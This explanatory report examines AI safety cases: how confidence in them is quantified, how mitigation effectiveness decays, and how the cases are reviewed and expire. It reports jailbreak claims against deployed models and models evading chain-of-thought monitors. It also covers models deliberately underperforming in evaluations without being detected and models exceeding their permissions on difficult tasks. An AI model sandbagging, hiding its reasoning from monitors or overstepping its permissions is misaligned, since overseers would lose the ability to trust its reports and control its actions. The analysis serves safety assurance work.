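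In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater (a doubt about the claim) counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it. One unresolved doubt at the bottom of the argument can therefore leave the conclusion unsupported. This strict rule prevents a developer from listing a serious objection and then ignoring it.

Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own cases because they are trying to show that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that opponents try to show that it is unsafe. The search starts within the team, then moves to experts elsewhere in the company and finally to outsiders, and the team revises the case after each round. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers weren't strongly biased towards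 confirming that the system was safe. According to Rushby, the external review of DeepMind's scheming case also used Assurance 2.0.

Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first, among those that would not break the logic or force a redesign. The team adds the probability that the defeater is true to the confidence it would gain by refuting it, then divides by the effort required. In their example, the doubt about detection scores 1.38 and the doubt about shutdown 0.85. But the gains in confidence are only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, so the gains barely affect the score. The doubt about detection would still score 1.25 and come first even if refuting it added no confidence. They recognise the imbalance and suggest testing different weights, but multiplying the probability by the gain would probably be better than adding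 them.

### Residual doubts

The developer may not be able to eliminate every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some to remain as residual doubts if someone estimates the risk from each and explicitly accepts it. These doubts can concern the logic, the evidence, or whether a valid step holds in the context where people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a category for events outside the developer's control.

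They also found a difficulty that is likely to recur with AI. The developer can't test for a type of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for new attacks after release. But it can't be sure that its monitoring will recognise an attack of an unknown type. To accept this doubt, it has to estimate the risk from undetected new attacks, which it couldn't do in the first place. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which would mean arguing that society or the system could withstand such an attack, and that argument would also need evidence.

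### Putting a number on the whole argument

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating confidence in the seven-day claim. One multiplies the probabilities that the parts of the argument are true, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit on confidence that holds even if the parts are related.

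The argument's seven parts, three pieces of evidence and four side-claims, have illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90%. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of about 17%. The other method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, and since the doubts add up to 150%, it gives zero. To reach 95% confidence overall, each part would need about 99.3% by either method. A full safety case is much larger, and with 100 equally strong parts, each would need about 99.95%. It is hard to imagine anyone being that confident about what a company's managers will do under pressure.

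A thorough case can also score worse than a careless one, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these scores are useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points, but that nobody should treat them as the real probability that a system is safe. They think producing the scores still improves the case. They suggest that a realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

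In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two methods for general use. Their new method depends on how the claims relate to one another:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every step must succeed | Multiply the confidences | Detect, revise and shut down within seven days |
| Each claim covers a different part of the risk | Average them, weighted by each part's share of the risk | Separate claims about separate hazards |
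| Different evidence supports the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | Testing and code analysis both indicate that software has no unreachable code |

They think multiplication is right for the seven-day claim, so Barrett and colleagues' low result stands, given the probabilities they assumed.

The approach in the last row of the table can raise confidence as evidence accumulates. If testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%, provided the two methods fail independently. If their failures overlapped completely, confidence would be 95%. The independence assumption also fails for many layered AI safeguards.

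Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by their confidence that the two methods are different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This can't be right if the 95% was justified, because a second piece of favourable evidence shouldn't reduce confidence. A 90% chance of 99.5% and a 10% chance of 95% would average about 99%. The published calculation is conservative, but it could discourage a developer from gathering more evidence.

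### Whether such numbers deserve trust

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows whether they work. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques. The techniques' developers had usually demonstrated them on an example where the answer looked plausible, without a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway varied the inputs and got implausible answers from nine of the 12. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

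In one of the counterexamples that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, an argument that a system was safe depended on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the technique lowered confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. In another, 19 strong claims hid one very weak claim because the technique gave something like an average.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. A very weak claim would have failed that check, and the case would have stopped there. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so 0.01% confidence in the list would reduce confidence in safety to 0.009%.

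This reply answers the counterexamples well, but it doesn't supply the missing validation. To validate a score of "95% confident", someone would have to collect many arguments with that score and check that about 95% of their conclusions were true. The reply also relies on reviewers to reject weak claims. They would certainly reject one at 0.01%, but they might accept one at 70%. Practitioners seem unconvinced by numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods and one had a positive view.

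Avoiding numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Their opposite example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost after managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather. A number is probably worth having if it is presented with the reasons for it, so that a manager who sees "95%" also sees which doubts make up the other 5%.

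### Carrying uncertainty into the result

The final risk estimate has to account for uncertainty about a mitigation's effectiveness. Suppose the developer in the earlier example sees a 70% chance that its safeguards let through 1% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, a 20% chance that they let through 4%, and a 10% chance that they let through 20%. The table compares ways to use these estimates, given a limit of $1 million a year.

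| Method | Expected harm per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value only | $200,000 | Yes |
| Conservative point value | $4 million | No |
| Range | $200,000 to $4 million | Unclear |
| Full distribution | Average of $700,000, with a 10% chance of $4 million | Yes on average |
| Most likely value with a tenfold safety margin | $2 million | No |

The same beliefs can lead to approval or refusal, depending on the method used to handle uncertainty. A developer should choose that method before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to choose the one that lets it release the model.

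A conservative point value is easy to check because a reviewer only has to agree that the truth is unlikely to be worse. But conservative values compound, as in the uplift model. If two independent factors each have a 10% chance of being ten times worse than expected, using the bad value for both raises the estimate 100-fold, even though both would be that bad only 1% of the time.

Simulation avoids this. A computer draws a value for each factor from its distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs. But the analyst has to specify which factors tend to go wrong together. If the two factors in the example always went wrong together, the 100-fold result would occur 10% of the time. A simulation also can't reveal that the formula itself is wrong, so the analyst still has to account for doubt about the argument separately.

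Reporting an estimate as a range openly shows the uncertainty but leaves the decision to the reader. It works best when the whole range falls on one side of the limit.

A developer could also put the uncertainty into the claim, stating that the probability of cyber harm above a given amount is no more than a given percentage, instead of that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this when the purpose is to make a strong case for a probability, because the argument then has to justify the number directly. Barrett and colleagues note that a weaker claim of this kind may justify more confidence than an absolute one.

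### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to apply a margin when they decide whether large-scale risks from their most capable models are acceptable. The margin must account for the chance that the model may gain capabilities after the assessment, that testers may not have drawn out everything it can do (under-elicitation), and that people may get around the mitigations.

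The Code doesn't set a size for the margin. A developer can choose one by estimating how much each problem could multiply the risk. Suppose later improvements could raise an attacker's chance of success by half, the tests could have missed half of the model's ability to help, and new ways around the safeguards could let through four times as many attempts. Together these would multiply the risk by 1.5 × 2 × 4 = 12. To stay under $1 million in the example, the developer would need an initial estimate of about $83,000, which requires safeguards that are 99.6% effective instead of 95%. If the developer's estimates already allowed for these problems, adding the margin would count them twice.

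Developers' public statements make it hard to tell whether they leave a margin between estimated and acceptable risk, because a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized" could include a large margin or none. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for Fable 5's classifiers, but not in this sense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns more generally that new safety practices for frontier AI are often misaligned with established risk management.

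### Asking experts and reporting their disagreement

Many of the numbers in a safety case have to come from experts. In a Delphi exercise, each expert gives an estimate separately, sees a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revises the estimate, often over several rounds. This lets experts learn from one another without the most senior person deciding the answer.

Barrett and colleagues didn't have the time or access to consult human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play economists, policy analysts and other specialists. The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if they roughly agreed. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, their probabilities matched outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyberattack template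 were to be true. The panel put seven of them at between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model would scheme, at 19%.

When Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times, the answers changed by only a few percentage points, which they count as an advantage because others can reproduce the result. But copies of one model share training and tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who studied the problem separately. The procedure also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least from round to round, although an answer can stay stable without being well informed. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

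Human experts often disagree, and a single summary number can hide this. Suppose five experts estimate the share of otherwise successful attempts that a safeguard lets through:

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

In the running example, the median of 1% gives expected harm of $200,000 a year. The average is 5.3%, which gives $1.06 million, just over the limit. Without expert E, the average would be under 1.7% and expected harm about $330,000. The decision therefore depends on whether E knows something the others don't.

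The safety case should give all five estimates and the reasons for each. E may have found a way around the safeguard, in which case the others should revise their estimates, or E may have assumed a more skilled attacker. If the disagreement remains, the developer should show how the conclusion changes with each estimate. The Metaculus exercise offers a little support for reporting the spread, since the panel's answers were wrong more often when members disagreed, although the result was borderline.

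Testing experts on questions with known answers also helps, since the virologists had good credentials but forecast the laboratory trial inaccurately.

How a developer presents the result can also affect the decision. Barrett and colleagues recommend describing a risk by how often things go wrong, because people tend to take more risks when they hear how often things go right. By that reasoning, "lets through 1 in 100" is better than "99% effective". They also recommend showing executives separate ratings for the evidence, the argument and the extent of expert agreement, so that executives don't rely on one confident-looking number for all three.

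### The danger of false assurance

Some critics think that a safety case can make matters worse. The best known, Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argues that safety cases are poorly suited to risks that are hard to model. She also argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, so they may write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. Feakins and colleagues report a similar criticism from Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases for frontier AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people think about the risk. He would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

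The difficulty with unknown cyberattacks supports Leveson's view. A safety argument needs a list of what could go wrong, and for frontier AI nobody can show that the list is complete. A well-organised case with 100 claims may look more convincing than a page of worries, even if both omit the most important danger.

People who favour safety cases reply that developers make these assumptions anyway, and that a written argument exposes them. A company that only announced it could shut its model down within a week might never have to explain how it would detect a new kind of attack, or whether its managers would act. Feakins and colleagues also think that the critics are partly describing badly done safety cases, and that a case developers begin early enough can still change the system's design.

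One proposed remedy is for reviewers to read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. Still, it has much in common with the outside challengers Barrett and colleagues recommend, and both would counter the bias that worries Leveson.

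Both sides are probably right about different cases. Writing down an assumption helps only if someone knowledgeable and independent enough challenges it and the developer has to respond. The record of defeaters gives a reviewer some idea of whether this happened. If the criticism led to new safeguards, more testing or a weaker claim, the process was probably useful. If it led only to better wording, the developer may have become more confident without making the system any safer.

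## How and how fast effectiveness assumptions go out of date

An effectiveness figure describes a mitigation at the time of the test, however carefully the developer has allowed for uncertainty. Afterwards, attackers learn, the developer changes the model, tests and monitors become less informative, other models catch up, and people use the system in ways nobody tested. Researchers have measured the speed of only some of these changes.

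### Attackers learn

A red team stops searching when its contract ends, but the public carries on. Suppose a flaw takes 5,000 hours of searching to find, on average. A red team that spends 500 hours has about a 10% chance of finding it before release. If 1,000 users then each spend an hour a week looking, they will find it after about five weeks on average, and once one of them publishes it, everyone can use it. (These numbers are invented.)

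It is hard to say when, or whether, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed, even though the dates are unusually well documented. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed shortly afterwards to have bypassed the safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using the model because of another reported jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* quotes Anthropic's objection that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

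The safeguards lasted three days at most if any reported bypass counts as a defeat, but if only a universal jailbreak counts, they were still undefeated, at least by the attacks FAR.AI's toolkit could build, when FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July, seven weeks after release. A safety case that lists "a new jailbreak" as a reason for review therefore has to define the term, or the developer and the reviewer may disagree about whether the case has expired.

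Repairing the safeguard took longer than allegedly defeating it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the reported requests. The Decoder notes that this filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often, so the false-positive rate in the original safety case was also out of date.

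One case isn't enough to estimate a typical lifetime, and most published results measure hours of expert effort instead of days since release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance that a safeguard breaks on a single attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

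Gray Swan tests each new release, so these figures describe safeguards around the time of launch. To measure how quickly a safeguard becomes less effective, Gray Swan would have to retest the same model with attacks discovered since then. There is some reason to expect a decline. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests, and that its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, thinks attackers are becoming more sophisticated.

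Developers also learn over time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work and attacks each model with its latest automated red-teaming systems. Checking old jailbreaks stops attackers from reusing them. The automated attacks are better evidence about new jailbreaks, provided OpenAI's systems improve as fast as real attackers do.

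### The model changes

A more capable model can work on a task for longer, which gives it more opportunities to do something harmful. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(6/4)) in six months. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, six months is also the longest that OpenAI may wait under its European commitments before reassessing the safety reports for its most capable models.

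Suppose the chance of a forbidden action is proportional to the length of the task, and a monitor catches 80% of such actions. To keep the number of missed actions constant over those six months, the monitor's miss rate would have to fall from 20% to about 7%. After a year, tasks would be eight times as long and the miss rate would have to be 2.5%. Forbidden actions would increase less than this if people kept giving models short tasks, or if newer models misbehaved less per hour of work.

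Old tests also become less representative as models take on longer tasks. After its trouble with a long-running model in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the "horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", meaning the length of the model's sequences of actions in actual use. It also says that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents made the model behave more safely in use.

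The same problem affects safeguards against misuse. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model may refuse at first, then comply as the user gradually changes the context. A single-prompt block rate therefore becomes less useful as people have longer conversations with models, even if the rate stays the same.

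A new model can also make an old figure too pessimistic. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible, using a test informed by the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This large improvement is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not already seen.

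The change from 48% to zero also shows why a steady rate of decay is a poor assumption for alignment training, since the figure can jump in either direction when a new model arrives. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation.

### The evidence gets weaker

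Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If it falls, a developer may still see few alerts and wrongly conclude that little is going wrong.

Researchers expected that this might happen. In mid-2025, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile". On 5 March 2026, OpenAI published more reassuring results. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company gave 13 models simple instructions about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and that the models mostly failed to follow them. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either,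 so this was good evidence that monitors could rely on what they read.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, almost exactly six months later. Forkast reports that controllability, the model's ability to control its own chain of thought, was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. This rise is bad for anyone relying on a monitor, although Forkast describes it as an improvement. A safety case that used the March result to argue that models can't hide their reasoning would have needed a new argument for Astra.

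OpenAI acknowledges in its overview that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks on request. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

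These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can do so, but not that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense, because if a model has to write out a complicated plan, the monitor can read it.

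However, models may need to write out less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

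Weaker monitoring can also make alignment results look better than they are. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's would produce the same result even if both models misbehaved equally often. The explanation may well be better alignment, since Astra also did better in the test of staying within its permissions, but a developer can't attribute the whole reduction to better alignment without first measuring how much misbehaviour the monitor misses on each model.

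Capability tests have a similar problem. An inability argument depends on the model having tried its best, but Astra could fail a test on purpose without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's overview gives no figure for how often Astra recognises that it is being tested, so the other results can't be adjusted for this.

OpenAI said it based the first of its proposed capability limits on monitorability because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. There are too few measurements to say how fast this happens. The change from Sol to Astra was one large step between two models, so dividing it by the number of months between them would not give a reliable trend.

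### Other models catch up

A safeguard can work as well as before but come to prevent less harm, because attackers can use another model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter most because users can remove the refusal training and run the model without a classifier, and no company can ban them.

In the earlier uplift model example, ten attackers a year would achieve an expected 0.52 successful attacks with an unprotected assistant and 0.26 with a safeguarded one, so the safeguards prevent 0.26 successful attacks a year. If someone releases an equally capable open-weight model and all ten attackers switch to it, the expected number returns to 0.52. The closed model's safeguards would still perform as well in red-team tests but would no longer prevent any successful attacks.

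How soon this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. It compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The length of the lag in months therefore depends a good deal on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates.

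| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

These estimates measure different abilities, so they don't show that the gap is widening. The cyber figure is the relevant one for a safety case about cyberattacks, and it gives a developer two or three more months than the general average. Attackers may have to wait longer before they can run such a model cheaply at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier AI within a year.

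Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. FAR.AI's toolkit broke two of the four leading models it tested for under $300 each. According to the blog baquir.is-a.dev, Anthropic found during the dispute over Fable 5 that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, showed the behaviour that had alarmed the government. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. Like Anthropic's draft severity scale, the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system would take into account what attackers can already get elsewhere, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

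Catching up can also weaken defences outside the AI system. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and have relied on attackers needing time to work out the flaw from the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A safety case that relies on users installing updates in time would need a new estimate of how long they have.

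Safeguards on closed models are still useful, because a delay of four to seven months gives software companies time to use the better model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But the benefit is temporary, and a safety case that credits the safeguard with the same reduction in total risk for two years probably overstates the benefit.

### The system is used in new ways

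A safety case covers particular users, tools and products, and developers add new ones quickly. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, an agent for cybersecurity work, on 5 November 2026, nine weeks after Astra. A general assistant can refuse most requests to attack a computer system, but a security product has to help with some. A block rate measured on the assistant is therefore weak evidence about the security product, even if the underlying models are similar.

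An AI company's internal use of its models can change even faster. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had increased a hundredfold in six months. If harmful actions rose in proportion to that use, a monitor that had missed 20% of them would need to miss only 0.2% to keep the number of missed actions the same. Most of the computing probably goes to routine work, so the risk may have grown much less, but a safety case from the start of that period would have described a company that devoted far less of its computing power to this use.

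Staff also use versions of a model that customers never see. Researchers often need "helpful-only" variants, which have no guardrails, to test what a model can do. Refusal training provides no protection against misuse by someone with access to such a variant, however well the public version scored. Transformer warns that a malicious employee, or outsiders who broke into the company, could misuse these models.

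Developers sometimes remove a limit deliberately. Fable 5 was released with a hidden restriction on its use for AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed the policy the next day, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Any safety case that relied on the restriction would have been out of date within a day, without an attack or a technical fault.

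Changes in how a model is used are the easiest cause of expiry to detect, because the developer makes most of them itself. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI now requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case. This should catch jobs that have no safety case, but it won't catch a job that has gradually grown beyond what its safety case covers unless someone compares the two.

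### How often a safeguard would need testing

The proof-test formula from the process industries gives a rough idea of how often a developer should check a safeguard. If the safeguard is defeated at an average rate *λ*, and a test every *T* years discovers any defeat, the share of time that it is out of action is about *λT* ÷ 2. Suppose that attackers defeat a safeguard twice a year without the developer noticing, and that the developer wants it out of action less than 10% of the time:

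*2 × T ÷ 2 < 0.1, so T < 0.1 years*

This is 36.5 days, or about five weeks. The next table uses the exact average instead of the approximation. As in the earlier example, expected harm without safeguards is $20 million a year. The table assumes that the safeguard stops 99% of attempts while it works and none after it is defeated.

| Time between tests | Share of time out of action | Expected harm per year |
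|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.9% | $580,000 |
| 2 weeks | 3.7% | $940,000 |
| 5 weeks | 9% | $2.0 million |
| 3 months | 21% | $4.4 million |
| 6 months | 37% | $7.5 million |

Testing every five weeks would meet the 10% target, but expected harm would be twice the $1 million limit. To stay within that limit, the developer would have to test about every two weeks. Blocking more attempts while the safeguard worked would make little difference, because even if it stopped every attempt during that time, testing every five weeks would still leave expected harm of about $1.8 million.

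The rate of two defeats a year is invented, and real rates are hard to estimate. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no highly effective public jailbreak in at least six months. That is encouraging, but if such jailbreaks appear at a constant rate, six months without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as six a year. At that rate, meeting the 10% target would require a test every 12 days.

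The formula also assumes that defeats occur at a constant rate, which is more realistic for valves than for AI safeguards. Attackers search hardest after a release, and one new technique may defeat several models in the same week. If most defeats come in the first month, a long average interval between them understates the risk during that month.

It also assumes instant repair. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a month to respond to a new jailbreak, a figure they call an arbitrary stand-in. With two defeats a year and a month to repair each, the safeguard would be out of action about 17% of the time even if the developer discovered every defeat immediately, so no testing schedule could meet the 10% target. The developer would have to fix jailbreaks faster or restrict access while it worked on them.

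A proof test can show whether a valve is stuck, but a search for jailbreaks can miss one that exists. If each test had only a 50% chance of finding a defeat, the average defeat would go unnoticed for three times as long as it would if tests always found it. With tests every five weeks, the safeguard would then not be working for more than a quarter of the time.

Finally, attempts can cluster in the periods when a safeguard is down. If it is down 10% of the time, but word spreads and half of all attempts come during those periods, about half of the attempts meet no safeguard, rather than 10%. All four problems make the risk worse than the formula implies, so five weeks is better read as the longest defensible interval under these numbers than as a recommendation.

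### Which mitigations should last longest

A mitigation should last longer if it doesn't depend on recognising harmful text, on how a particular model thinks, or on attackers using a particular product. The ranking below, longest-lasting first, is based on that reasoning. It is tentative because nobody has followed a large number of AI mitigations until they failed.

| Mitigation | What would make it ineffective | Evidence about how long it lasts |
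|---|---|---|
| Checks outside the AI system, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | New ways around the check | Works whichever model an attacker uses, but the Firefox result shows that outside defences can weaken |
| A central control for stopping models | A model running outside the controlled infrastructure | The design, with little operating history |
| Limits on who may use a model | Stolen access, or an equally capable open-weight model | Epoch AI's lag of roughly four to seven months |
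| Sandboxing | A model able to find holes in it | Known escapes, but no failure rate |
| Alignment training and monitoring of reasoning | A new model | Large changes between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| Refusals and classifiers | A new jailbreak | Minutes to hours of expert effort in AISI's tests |

OpenAI's Control Room, its system for stopping research models, is an example of a mitigation designed to last. Raj reports that OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the software that produces every model's output, which has fewer and more uniform parts, rather than in the code for individual research jobs, which changes often and is written by many teams. If the control service becomes unavailable, no research model can produce output, so a fault should interrupt research rather than leave models running with no way to stop them. Someone or something must still decide that a model needs stopping,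 and that decision may rely on a monitor that has become less effective.

The share of time a mitigation is out of action depends on how long it takes to repair as well as how long it lasts. A classifier that fails once a month and takes a day to fix is out of action about 3% of the time, while a monitoring method that works for two years and then takes a year to replace is out of action a third of the time. Refusals and classifiers are at the bottom of the table, but a developer can retrain a classifier within days and test it against the attack that defeated it. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning unreadable, a patch won't make it readable again, and the developer may have to choose between the more capable model and the monitor.

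## How safety cases are reviewed, updated and withdrawn

Mitigations lose their effectiveness at very different speeds, so a safety case should state its validity period, meaning the time or conditions within which people may rely on it. A developer can set that period to end on a fixed date, when a specified event happens, or at whichever comes first.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

A fixed expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. If a case expires on 30 June, the developer has to re-examine it, and may find that a classifier is turned off for some users or that a monitor covers less traffic than it used to. The drawback is that problems can go unreviewed until the expiry date. With reviews every six months, an assumption that fails at a random time will go unreviewed for three months on average.

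An event can prompt a review the same day, but only if someone notices it and agrees that it is on the list. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly about what counts as a jailbreak, and a developer that doesn't want to withdraw a product has a reason to prefer the narrower definition. Gradual changes may never trigger a review. If a company's internal use of a model grows by 10% a month, no single month looks remarkable, but after a year its use has roughly tripled.

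Nuclear operators use both methods. They have to justify a safety claim afresh after a significant change to a system, and they carry out a periodic safety review of the whole plant, usually every ten years. That interval is reasonable for a plant that runs for decades on much the same equipment, with engineers checking each modification as they make it. AI developers replace their models every few months, so most of the models covered by a ten-year review would already be out of use.

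### The calendars AI developers follow

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI writes a Model Report for each model in scope, with the results of its risk assessment and mitigations. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

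Even without such an event, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code of Practice.

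The exception for unchanged capabilities is the most worrying for safeguards against misuse. Attackers can find new ways past a model's classifiers even if the model stays the same, so the six-monthly decision could leave an outdated effectiveness figure in place. OpenAI would then rely on the event trigger, which works only if the company has heard about the new attacks. The exception for an upcoming release saves work, but it leaves a gap if customers can still use the older model after the new one comes out.

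| What is under review | When the review takes place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reports on its most capable models | Every six months, with three exceptions, and after certain events |
| OpenAI's framework as a whole | At least every 12 months |
| Anthropic's risk reports | At least twice in 2026, in February and August |
| Google DeepMind's capability results | At each regular round of tests |
| A nuclear plant | About every ten years, and after significant changes |

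OpenAI's yearly review covers the rules in its framework, not individual models. OpenAI counts the 12 months from the dates when SB 53 and the Code took effect, and it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It could therefore find every rule adequate even though the safety case for a particular model had expired.

Under the framework, OpenAI also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities and building better software around it. A test result from six months ago may therefore understate what an attacker can get from the same model now.

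OpenAI also ties reviews to the stages of a model's development. Its September guidelines asked for a safety argument before frontier training, and by November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. These are sensible times for a review because the model is about to reach more people and systems. But a released model may stay in the final stage for months, with no later stage to trigger another review.

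### Conditions that would void a case

Google DeepMind uses a buffer to cover the time between reviews. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes this rule, which appears in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, the level at which it considers an ability dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level.

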